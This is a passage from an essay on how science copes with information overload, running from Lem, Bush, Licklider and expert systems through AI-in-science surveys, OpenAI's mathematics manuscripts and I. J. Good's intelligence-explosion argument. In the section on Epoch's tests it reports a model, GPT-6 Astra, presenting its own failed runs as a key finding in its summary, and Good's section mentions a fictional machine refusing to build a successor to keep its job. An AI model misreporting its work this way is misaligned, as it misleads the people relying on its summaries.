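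He was right, though, that the time a search takes depends largely on whether the problem can be divided into parts that can be solved separately. If a problem has a thousand parts with a hundred options each, testing every combination takes 100^1000 trials. If the machine can settle each part separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby hoped that social and economic problems could often be divided in this way, but he conceded that nobody had explored the question properly.

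Lem agreed that a designer who planned every step would limit the machine to what he could plan. He concluded that engineers might have to build the amplifier as a black box, without knowing how it worked inside.

### Information farming

Ashby wanted to start with every possibility and filter them, but Lem thought there would soon be too many. Lem wrote that a computer performing a million operations a second could deal with five variables in two hours, but that six would keep 30,000 such computers busy for several dozen years. He described the task as running through the variables' values, although that would not produce such a jump. His figures roughly fit if each variable is a yes or a no and the computer has to test every possible rule connecting them, since there are 2^32 such rules for five variables and 2^64 for six.

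His alternative was to grow theories. A fertilised egg develops into an animal without anyone writing down the chemistry, and Lem reckoned that the whole surface of the Earth would not have room for the formulas. In his seventh chapter he proposed farming scientific information in the same way:

1. Chemists make several trillion large molecules that grow and change, in the hope that some will change in step with a real process.
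2. A "sieve" with sensors on the real process compares it with the molecules at each stage and keeps only the ones that match.
3. The survivors are working models of that one process. The farm grows such models for every process of the same kind.
4. A second generation of molecules has to match the first generation instead of the real processes, with each molecule leaving out some of the details. Those that leave out something important fail at the next sieve.
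5. What survives contains only what all the processes have in common, and this is a theory. Theories can then compete in the same way to produce more general ones.

A programmer today would recognise this as an evolutionary algorithm run in a vat. Lem admitted that nobody knew how to make the molecules, and compared himself to a man who taught dragon-fighting to a pupil who could never find a dragon.

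The farm would still need scholars to decide at the start which variables mattered, and someone to put the finished theories into language that people understand. The barrier could easily return at that second point, because a farm that produced a million theories a year would overwhelm its readers faster than the journals ever did. Lem expected the opposite. He wrote that scientists now have to refine the ore of information themselves, but that in future they would receive the pure metal and build theories out of other theories. He was right that one good theory can replace thousands of observations, but nothing in his procedure ensures that the theories would be few or general.

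### Specialisation and better tools

Scientists have coped with a growing literature by dividing into small groups whose work one person can follow. This keeps the reading manageable, but each specialty still needs scientists. Lem compared science to a tree whose branches keep dividing. If the branches multiply faster than the scientists, some will have nobody to study them. A civilisation would then have to choose which subjects to study, which Lem considered a defeat. The defeat would be mild if the neglected subjects were the least valuable, but he denied that anyone could tell in advance which those were.

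Better tools are a more serious answer, because Lem's loop leaves them out. He treated each scientist as a channel of fixed capacity, though a chemist with a computer can handle far more data than one without. By his figures, discoveries double every thirty years while the workforce doubles every ten. Tools that doubled the amount of work each scientist could do every ten years, an improvement of about 7 per cent a year, would let science keep up the same pace without a larger workforce. Computers have improved calculation faster than that for decades, but nobody has achieved that rate in clinical trials, because patients still take just as long to recover.

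*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a post on the Progress Forum, makes the optimistic case. It argues that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them, and that the rate of growth depends on the balance between the two. Growth has sped up over the long run, so people's improvement has generally outpaced the difficulty, and the post treats the slowdown of the past fifty years as an aberration. This is a fair account of history, but some of that improvement came from adding researchers, and Lem expected their number to stop growing. After that, all further improvement would have to come from making each researcher more effective, and machines would have to provide most of it.

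## From finding documents to producing knowledge

Once a civilisation has no more scientists to recruit, it has to get more out of the ones it has. Nearly twenty years before Lem described this problem, Bush had proposed a machine to help with it, but the machine left all the reading to people. Over the next half century, engineers gave machines more and more of the work, until programs were drawing conclusions from material that no person had looked at.

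### Tools for people who read

Bush complained in 1945 that researchers still searched the scientific record with methods from the age of square-rigged ships. He blamed much of this on indexes. A library keeps a document in one place, under one heading, so a searcher has to work down from class to subclass to find it, then start again for the next one. Because the mind moves from one idea to another by association, Bush wanted a machine that could store those associations.

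In his example, the owner of a memex wants to know why the short Turkish bow seems to have beaten the English longbow in the Crusades. He finds an encyclopedia article, then a passage in a history book, and presses a key to join them. He adds a side trail on the elasticity of materials and a page of his own notes. Several years later, a friend mentions how stubbornly people resist new inventions. The owner remembers that Europeans failed to adopt the Turkish bow, calls up the trail and copies it for the friend's memex.

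Bush reckoned that an owner who added 5,000 pages a day would take hundreds of years to fill the memex. But to read that many pages in an eight-hour day, he would have to finish one about every six seconds. The memex would not have made anyone read faster, so any relief would have come from trails of linked documents made by other people. Bush expected a new profession of "trail blazers", and a reader who followed a good trail could skip whatever it left out. Nobody built the memex, though links between web pages later served part of its purpose.

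In 1960 a computer user normally had to think a problem through completely, write a program and wait for the result. Licklider wanted computers to help earlier as well, with "formulative thinking", in which a person is still working out what the problem is. A researcher might sketch a rough curve, see at once where the data departed from it, and change her hypothesis before trying again. Computers were too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so he proposed that many users share a machine.

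In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), a study for the Council on Library Resources, J. C. R. Licklider looked ahead to the year 2000. He accepted the printed page as a way of displaying text but objected that books are passive, so readers have to carry them home and find what they need themselves. He proposed "procognitive systems", which would store the contents of the literature in a computer and process them for the reader. She would specify the procedure, watch it run and change it if the result looked wrong. For example, she might ask whether two groups of experiments agreed and get an answer instead of a list of books.

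Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, focused on the reader instead of the library. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as a single system that engineers could improve. To show how much tools matter, he tied a brick to a pencil and tried to write with it. He argued that people who had only such pencils would write less and would probably think differently. He wanted to build tools that would instead help people think better. One of his imagined users breaks an argument into statements and links each one to the statements it depends on, so a reader can call up the grounds for any conclusion.

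This was augmentation, which raises the amount a person can understand. Engelbart borrowed from Ashby's idea of an intelligence amplifier, but in his version the extra intelligence belonged to the person and the machine together. He also wanted his team to use each new tool to build the next one. This resembles the feedback loop that Good later described for machines, except that people remain part of it and set its pace. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared screens to an audience in San Francisco. These tools let readers move around a text much faster, although they still had to read it themselves.

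### Putting the expert's knowledge into a program

In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began work on DENDRAL, a program for identifying molecules. Chemists break a substance into charged fragments in a mass spectrometer, weigh the fragments, and then try to work out the whole molecule's structure. The number of possible structures can be very large. For example, an amine, a compound built around a nitrogen atom, can have 20 carbon atoms joined to that nitrogen in 14,715,813 arrangements, even if the carbon chains contain no rings or double bonds.

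DENDRAL took a molecule's formula and the weights of its fragments. It generated possible structures, used chemists' rules to exclude most of them, predicted how each remaining structure would break up, and ranked the structures by how well the predictions matched the measurements. The chemist received a short list and made the final choice. DENDRAL used experts' knowledge to do much of what Ashby had called selection.

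Feigenbaum concluded that such a program's power comes mainly from its knowledge of its subject, and much less from any general method of reasoning. Programs built on this principle became known as expert systems. MYCIN, which a Stanford group developed in the 1970s, used some 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. A typical rule stated how strongly certain features of a bacterium indicated that it belonged to a particular species. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues had eight specialists judge prescriptions for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who or what had written them. The specialists found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's own faculty. Doctors never adopted MYCIN for routine use.

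The user of an expert system doesn't have to read the literature. A doctor answers questions about a patient's symptoms and laboratory results and gets a recommendation. But this moves the overload from the many people who use the system to the few who maintain it, because they still have to read the journals, turn them into rules, and revise the rules when the journals change. Feigenbaum found that getting knowledge out of experts through interviews took so long that it held back everything else, and he called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

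One solution was for programs to find the rules themselves. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, searched the spectra of known molecules for regularities in how the molecules broke up. In 1976 its developers published the rules it had found for a family of steroids in a chemistry journal, making a small addition to what chemists knew.

### Two literatures that nobody had joined

Bush had worried about papers that fail to reach the people who need them, citing Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity went unnoticed for a generation. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, pointed out that knowledge can remain undiscovered even when every paper reaches the right readers. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), he described several ways this happens. A published result may refute a theory without anyone connecting the two, or many weak tests may amount to strong evidence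 that nobody has combined. He was most interested in arguments whose two halves lie in different specialties.

He found a real one in medicine. People with Raynaud's disease have fingers and toes that turn white and painful in the cold because the small blood vessels close too far. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, also from 1986, he joined two groups of findings:

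1. Nutrition researchers had found that people who eat fish oil have thinner blood, that their platelets, the cells that start clots, clump together less, and that their blood vessels constrict less readily.
2. Researchers on Raynaud's disease had found that many patients have thick blood, platelets that clump too easily and vessels that constrict too readily.
3. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's disease.

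The following year, Swanson counted 25 papers that supported the first statement and 34 that supported the second. The two groups hardly cited each other. Anyone who had read both groups could have drawn the conclusion, but nutrition researchers have no particular reason to read papers about a condition that causes cold fingers.

The inference is weaker than it looks. If thick blood is a consequence of Raynaud's disease rather than a cause, thinning the blood may do nothing for the patient. The effect of fish oil may also be too small to matter. Swanson had produced a hypothesis that only a trial could test. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported one in *Fish-Oil Dietary Supplementation in Patients with Raynaud's Phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. Among those whose Raynaud's had no other underlying disease, five of the eleven who took fish oil no longer had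 an attack when the researchers chilled their hands, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not improve. With so few people, chance would produce a difference that favourable about one time in eight, so the trial was encouraging but far from conclusive.

Swanson found this connection with ordinary database searches and a lot of reading. Later he and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to automate the first part of this work. The user supplies two sets of article titles, and the program lists the terms that occur in both. People throw out the useless terms, read the papers behind the promising ones and judge whether the argument holds.

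A machine that finds such connections relieves the most serious form of overload but creates a new one. Ten thousand specialties make about 50 million pairs. If only one pair in a thousand contains a plausible hypothesis, a complete search would leave scientists with 50,000 hypotheses, each needing a test comparable to a trial of fish oil.

Language models can now search in this way without a list of shared terms. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that the model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks those problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. OpenAI was deservedly mocked for the announcement,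 but Bush would have been delighted with a model that could find papers a specialist had missed while keeping a list of these problems.

### Patterns in data that nobody will look at

By the 1990s, instruments and businesses were filling databases faster than analysts could examine them. In *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery in Databases* (1996), Usama Fayyad, Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro and Padhraic Smyth set out a general procedure for finding patterns in data that are valid, new, potentially useful and ultimately understandable. They called this process knowledge discovery and divided it into nine steps, using "data mining", the popular name for the whole process, for only one of them.

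One of their examples was SKICAT, a program that Fayyad had built with astronomers at the California Institute of Technology to catalogue the objects in a photographic survey of the northern sky. It shows what each step involves:

1. Learn the subject and set a goal. The astronomers wanted to know which of the specks on their photographs were stars and which were galaxies.
2. Choose the data. The digitised photographs came to about three terabytes.
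3. Clean the data by removing noise and deciding what to do about missing values.
4. Reduce the data to what matters. SKICAT turned each speck into 40 measurements, such as its brightness and shape.
5. Decide what kind of task this is. Here it was classification, which means sorting items into known groups.
6. Choose a method. The team used decision trees, which sort an item by asking one question after another about its measurements.
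7. Run the method. SKICAT learned its questions from specks that astronomers had already identified on much sharper images.
8. Interpret and test the result. On specks it had not met before, SKICAT was right about 94 per cent of the time.
9. Use the result, in this case as a catalogue for further research.

The astronomers expected the photographs to show about a billion objects. A person classifying one every second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 139 years. SKICAT could also classify objects too faint for an astronomer to identify in the same images, because it had learned from sharper photographs. As in Ashby's scheme, the astronomers supplied only a test, the correct answers for a small sample, and the program found the rules.

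An accuracy of 94 per cent means 60 million mistakes in a billion objects, if the rate holds throughout, and no one can find them by looking. Astronomers can tolerate these errors when they count galaxies, because they can estimate how far the errors distort the total. The errors matter more to someone who books a night on a large telescope to study a single object.

Fayyad and his co-authors also stressed that a program searching a database for any pattern at all can find patterns that are due only to chance. Suppose a program tests 10,000 possible patterns in random numbers and reports those that would occur by chance only once in a thousand tries. It will report about ten, all of them worthless. For this reason, they insisted that people who know the subject should take part from start to finish.

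### When machines began to read for people

| Approach | What goes in | What the machine does | What comes out | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memex | Microfilmed pages | Stores and follows links | The linked pages | Choosing the links and reading every page |
| Symbiosis | A half-formed question | Calculates and plots at once | A quick test of an idea | Hypotheses and judgement |
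| Procognitive system | The contents of a library | Processes them by the reader's procedure | An answer | Choosing and correcting the procedure |
| Augmentation | Notes and arguments | Links and rearranges them | The same material in a clearer form | Reading and reasoning |
| Expert system | Facts about one case | Applies experts' rules | A ranked list or recommendation | Writing the rules and accepting or rejecting the advice |
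| Swanson's method | Two literatures | Finds the terms they share | A possible connection | Judging and testing it |
| Knowledge discovery | A database | Searches for patterns | Patterns or classifications | Goals, preparation and interpretation |

Computers went from helping people read to reading for them at different times for different material. Licklider proposed in 1965 that they do this for whole libraries. DENDRAL was soon doing it for mass spectra, and in the 1990s it became routine for large databases. Ordinary scientific papers came last, because programs could not interpret prose well enough. Language models removed that obstacle, so a researcher can now ask what a hundred papers conclude without opening any of them.

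This makes mistakes harder to detect. A reader who gets an irrelevant paper from a search program notices within a minute and moves on, but to discover that a language model has summarised a paper wrongly, she has to read the paper, which is the work she was trying to avoid. Checking a sample may not reveal the errors. If five of the hundred summaries contain a serious error and she checks ten at random, she has about a 58 per cent chance of finding no errors.

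Academic scientists do use language models this way. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 of them sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They may also have checked answers outside the chat, for example by reading the original paper. All three authors work for or with OpenAI. The scientists had chosen to sign up for its academic plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

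Liao and colleagues also found that the division of labour has shifted since Licklider assigned the hypotheses to people. When scientists have a particular question, they usually supply the idea and ask ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. When they are looking for a new direction, they often ask it what to investigate.

### Hours saved and hypotheses waiting

If this remedy works, scientists should by now feel some relief. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States and combined the answers with data on 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini and on more than 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week.

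That is a real gain, though much smaller than one might have expected from Licklider's records. If a machine had taken over the preparation that filled 85 per cent of his thinking time, he could have done almost seven times as much thinking in the same hours. Someone who saves seven hours in a 45-hour week can do about 18 per cent more work in the same time.

Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists put most of the saved time back into research, but about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent also said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data. A language model can suggest twenty proteins to investigate in a few minutes, but somebody then has to make the proteins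 and test them in living cells. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds automated laboratories, told Hall that these laboratories can so far handle mostly some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments with animals are much harder to automate.

Science can speed up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 20 hypotheses a year and tests them all. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 30 and, by speeding up the analysis, the number of tests to 24, the backlog grows by 6 a year even though the laboratory tests a fifth more. Whether the extra hypotheses are a burden depends on their quality. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that his team had not examined their quality, but he suspected that many were worth considering.

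Choosing among hypotheses is harder now that there are more of them. About half the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most said it gave them better access to ideas from other disciplines. A laboratory with a long list of hypotheses and money for only a few experiments faces Lem's problem on a small scale, since it cannot tell in advance which hypotheses matter. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for people who fund science.

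Of the scientists who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of it checking what the AI had produced. Forty-six per cent spent more than a quarter, which for someone who saves seven hours is more than an hour and three quarters.

All of this comes from asking people what they think, which can't settle some questions. To say how many hours AI has saved, a scientist has to guess how long the work would have taken without it, and people can guess badly. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown probably doesn't hold today, but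 there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

The survey cannot establish that AI caused the backlogs either, since a laboratory that lost a technician would also report a longer backlog. A percentage of scientists doesn't show how many hypotheses are waiting. Codreanu's team also recruited from online panels, where frequent users of AI may be more common, as Hall noted. The survey is still good evidence that many scientists feel the pressure at a later stage than they used to. Measuring relief would take a study that followed similar laboratories with and without AI and counted the hypotheses they confirmed or refuted.

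Publication records don't depend on memory. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study in *Science* of more than two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Researchers who used language models posted 36 to 60 per cent more preprints. The models may not have caused the whole difference, because productive researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools. But if the models did, and every scientist used them, the literature would grow by as much as it normally does in eight to twelve years at 4 per cent a year. Scientists would save time on their own papers but have many more to read.

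### 722 manuscripts in one day

This remedy should work most easily in mathematics, because mathematicians need no laboratory and can check a proof by formal rules. OpenAI has tested this on a large scale. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

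The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another result was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. In this weaker version, the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8.

Many of the manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had such a version. A mathematician can accept these results without reading their proofs, once she has confirmed that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. The statement is usually about a page long, while the proof may run to hundreds. No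 earlier remedy for overload removed the need to read a proof without asking anyone to trust a summary.

The remaining results needed human readers, and the weakness of that arrangement showed within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign and revised 14 more. The mistake had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two relied on the same construction. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own internal audit with finding the error, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

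The model can produce results faster than a specialist can check them. If each of the 372 families counts as one result, the model needed about 1,100 hours of thinking in total, which many copies working at once could finish in an afternoon. If a specialist needs a week to check one manuscript properly, all 722 would take her nearly fourteen years. Specialists can divide the work, and Lean versions will shorten it, but specialists also have their own research and students.

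Even finding the relevant manuscripts took effort. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied a list of abstracts about 40 pages long, which Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found overwhelming just to go through. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field and considered seven relevant. Only one of the seven had been checked in Lean. A proof checker like Lean can't help with this selection, because it doesn't assess a theorem's importance.

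The model certainly added to what mathematicians can prove, but for the time being it also gave them far more to read, and even a verified proof can be hard to understand. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them had they arrived by email from a stranger. OpenAI evidently expected people to have trouble, since it had described the manuscripts as raw research data and promised workshops to help mathematicians interpret them.

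### Finding what matters

One obvious response is to have another machine do the reading and pick out the few results a person should know about. That machine would have to judge which results are important, a task Bush left to his trail blazers and Licklider to the human partner. The research group Epoch AI has tested something close to this judgement by giving language models the tasks its own staff do and marking the results by the standard it applies to employees.

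*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round, the best two models met about 65 per cent of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures in its summary as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read only the summary.

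*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. In research work, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the key findings in their results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a problem for using models as filters, because a filter that favours machine-written papers would work worst on the material that is growing fastest.

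Human reviewers have had a similar problem with papers that AI agents wrote unaided. One complained, in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, that it was impossible to quickly separate the noise from what was important.

Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, and its staff did the marking, so the scores may not apply to a hospital or a mathematics department. The models are also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent in November, 17 points more than its predecessor had scored in October's round. Hong and colleagues had already dropped the task of drawing basic charts because a model usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates it. But anyone can see at a glance whether a chart is acceptable, whereas judging whether a model has chosen the right three papers out of a thousand would require knowing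 what was in the other 997.

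## Good's ultraintelligent machine

To pick the right three papers out of a thousand, a machine has to estimate how likely each one is to be what the reader needs. I. J. Good was working on this sort of problem in 1958, when he told an audience at IBM that machines would design better machines. He still treated the two subjects together in his famous 1965 paper, which has a few paragraphs on the intelligence explosion and eleven pages on how a library or a brain finds what it has stored.

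### From punched cards to an explosion

Good had spent about ten years at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, when IBM hired him as a consultant for a few weeks in 1958. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, his work at IBM covered information retrieval and an evaluation of the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. IBM's research journal published his *How Much Science Can You Have at Your Fingertips?* (1958) that year. In December he finished a report for the company, *Speculations Concerning Information Retrieval* (1958), in which he looked for a general theory of retrieval and considered what research on machine translation and artificial intelligence could contribute to it.

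A week later, in a lecture on the Perceptron that IBM printed in June 1959, he compared the brain to a card index. Suppose a librarian records each document's subjects by punching holes in a card with 300 positions. If each position stands for one index term, she can use only 300 terms. To use more, she can give each term a random set of ten positions and punch the holes for all of a document's terms on the same card. With twenty terms to a document, about half the positions end up with holes. To find documents on archery, she pulls out every card that has all ten archery holes. About one in a thousand unrelated cards will also have all ten by chance (a half multiplied by itself ten times), and she can set those aside.

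This was a real system called Zatocoding. Good suggested that the brain might economise in the same way, by using each neuron for many concepts. He even thought that a Perceptron might distinguish squares from circles by working like a very redundant card index. Otherwise he had little praise for the Perceptron. He credited Rosenblatt with choosing a good name and attracting publicity, and noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems. Even so, Good told the statistician David Banks in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996) that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb had provoked him to write the 1965 paper.

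Good ends the lecture with the explosion. He argued that once someone had built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, it could design a better one, and people could hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. He expected little warning, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size. He therefore wanted more work on imitating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He was too pessimistic about the warning. DENDRAL and SKICAT did useful work without anything like general intelligence, and people have had decades to get used to such programs.

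In his 1962 essay, Good argued that the intelligence explosion was affordable. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but humans appeared only in the last million or so. He concluded that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could then probably build one with the intelligence of a baby for many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate it, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

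This argument makes the doubtful assumption that the time evolution took indicates how hard the engineering will be. AI developers trained language models on human writing, a short cut that evolution never had, rather than starting with lizard-level intelligence and scaling it up.

In 1962, Good had in mind an explosion of science. He defined "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever developed, with retrieval and medicine taking giant strides every month. An editor of the volume cautioned that some problems might hold up even a very intelligent machine for a long time. The editor chose a poor example, psychical research, but the point is sound because experiments would still take time. By 1965 Good used "explosion" for intelligence itself, a claim that is easier to argue for but less specific about how fast medicine would advance.

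### Remembering as a search

Good estimated in 1965 that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. Computers could already store that many, but they could not find the right one as easily as a person does. Good thought that imitating human recall would be a big step towards ultraintelligence, so he treated recall as a special case of information retrieval. Someone trying to remember a name thinks of clues, which work like the index terms a reader gives to a library, and the memory is like the document being sought.

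His basic formula is

log P(D | W₁…Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁…Wₘ)

Here P(D) is the probability that document D is the one the reader wants, before she has given any clues. W₁ to Wₘ are the index terms she gives as clues. The left-hand side contains the probability that she wants D once she has given them. The last term, I, is the mutual information, the logarithm of the factor by which the clues together multiply the probability. The formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, written with logarithms so that multiplication becomes addition. If the clues are independent of one another, both in general and among readers who want D, I is the sum of the amounts that each clue contributes.

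Suppose a library has a million documents and a reader wants one of them, on archery in the Crusades. She gives the term "bow" and then "Crusades". Readers who want this document use "bow" 100 times as often as readers in general, and "Crusades" 1,000 times as often.

| Stage | Factor | Probability | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any clue | | 0.000001 | −6 |
| After "bow" | 100 | 0.0001 | −4 |
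| After "Crusades" | 1,000 | 0.1 | −1 |

Two clues have raised the probability from one in a million to one in ten. A third independent clue that multiplied it by ten would make the document a certainty. Multiplying it by 100 would give a probability of 10, which is impossible, so a clue that strong cannot be independent of the other two. Real clues overlap. For example, "archery" adds little once the reader has said "bow".

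Good's full theory therefore includes corrections for pairs of clues, triples and so on, and these are very hard to estimate. He assumed a vocabulary of 30,000 words, which gives about 450 million pairs and 4.5 trillion triples. Nobody could collect enough text to count how often they all occur together. Yet a person can see that "ferry" goes with "fare" without ever having seen the two words together, because "bus" goes with "fare" and a ferry is something like a bus. Good wanted machines to do this by sorting words that appear in similar contexts into "clumps".

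Good connected libraries with intelligent machines because both have to estimate the probabilities of things that have never happened. Some people define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, which requires such estimates.

An ideal system would list documents in order of probability and stop after ten, say, or when the probabilities added up to more than 0.95. Good credited Maron and Kuhns with having the same idea independently and working it out in more detail. *On Relevance, Probabilistic Indexing and Information Retrieval* describes their method, which gives each document a "relevance number" and ranks the results by it.

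Good also used human memory to reason about the machine's hardware. Neurons are too slow to check memories one at a time. If they did, the effort of finding a word would be proportional to its frequency rank, so the 10,000th most common word would take 1,000 times as much effort as the tenth. The statistics of language suggested to Good that effort grows with the logarithm of the rank, which makes the rarer word only four times as hard to find. He concluded that the brain queries all its memories at once, much as someone asks whether there is a doctor in the house. An ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at the same time.

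### Subassemblies and the economy of meaning

Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that excite one another and fire as a unit for about half a second. A word or familiar phrase often has its own assembly. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups that stay active after the assembly has broken up, typically for about ten seconds. They serve as clues that help determine which assembly fires next. The more subassemblies two words share, the more readily one brings the other to mind, so shared subassemblies serve the same function as mutual information in the retrieval formula.

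Good's best example is A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. The digit 6 alone does not determine the next digit, because different digits follow it in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, the last six always determine the next one. For example, the digit after 415926 is 5. Aitken can therefore keep going as long as traces of the last six assemblies are still active.

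Good admitted how speculative this was. He applied the card-index formula to the game of twenty questions to estimate that a word takes up about a thirtieth of the neurons in the cortex, and he called the result not much better than a guess.

He also had an economic theory of meaning. If people can express every fact in a hundred different ways, a memory that stored wordings would need a hundred entries for each fact and 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to connect two facts, while a memory that stored meanings would need only one entry for each fact and one link between them. The hundred was a pure guess, but the saving is large for any number much above one. This saving explains why people remember what a speaker meant long after they have forgotten the words, and Good thought that even a very expensive machine would need to economize in the same way.

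Its designers would not have to solve the philosophical problems of meaning first. Good expected a large artificial neural network to pick up meanings as a child does, through reward and correction. His choice of a neural network was an excellent guess, since today's language models are very large neural networks and nobody gave them a theory of meaning. Nobody has adopted his suggestion that the artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters.

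### The explosion argument, premise by premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He needed only one more sentence to get from there to the explosion. With its assumptions written out, the argument runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
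3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. Those machines are better designers in their turn, so the process repeats.
5. Machine intelligence therefore grows explosively and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

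Nobody is likely to dispute the second premise, and the third step follows from it by definition. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first premise, because a machine counts as ultraintelligent only if it is already better than everyone at design. In 1962 Good had allowed that machine intelligence might have a limit. The 1965 argument begins with a machine that already surpasses humans, so it gives no reason to think that there is no limit at the human level.

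The definition also compares the machine with one person at a time, though nobody designs a modern computer alone. A machine that outdid each engineer at a chip company might still get less done than all of them together. Its owners could make up the difference by running many copies, if they could afford them. Good roughly estimated that simulating a human brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron, and at that price they could have afforded only one.

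The fourth step is stronger than it may seem. The first ultraintelligent machine is the best machine that people could design, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their work. If its successor is also better at design, the same reasoning applies. However, the argument does not establish how large the improvements are or how long each takes, so repeated improvement need not end in an explosion. Somebody also has to manufacture each new design, and better designers do not necessarily make that quicker.

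Good considered an objection from science fiction, in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. This answers the objection only if the machine is willing to change beyond recognition.

### Bowden's objection

B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

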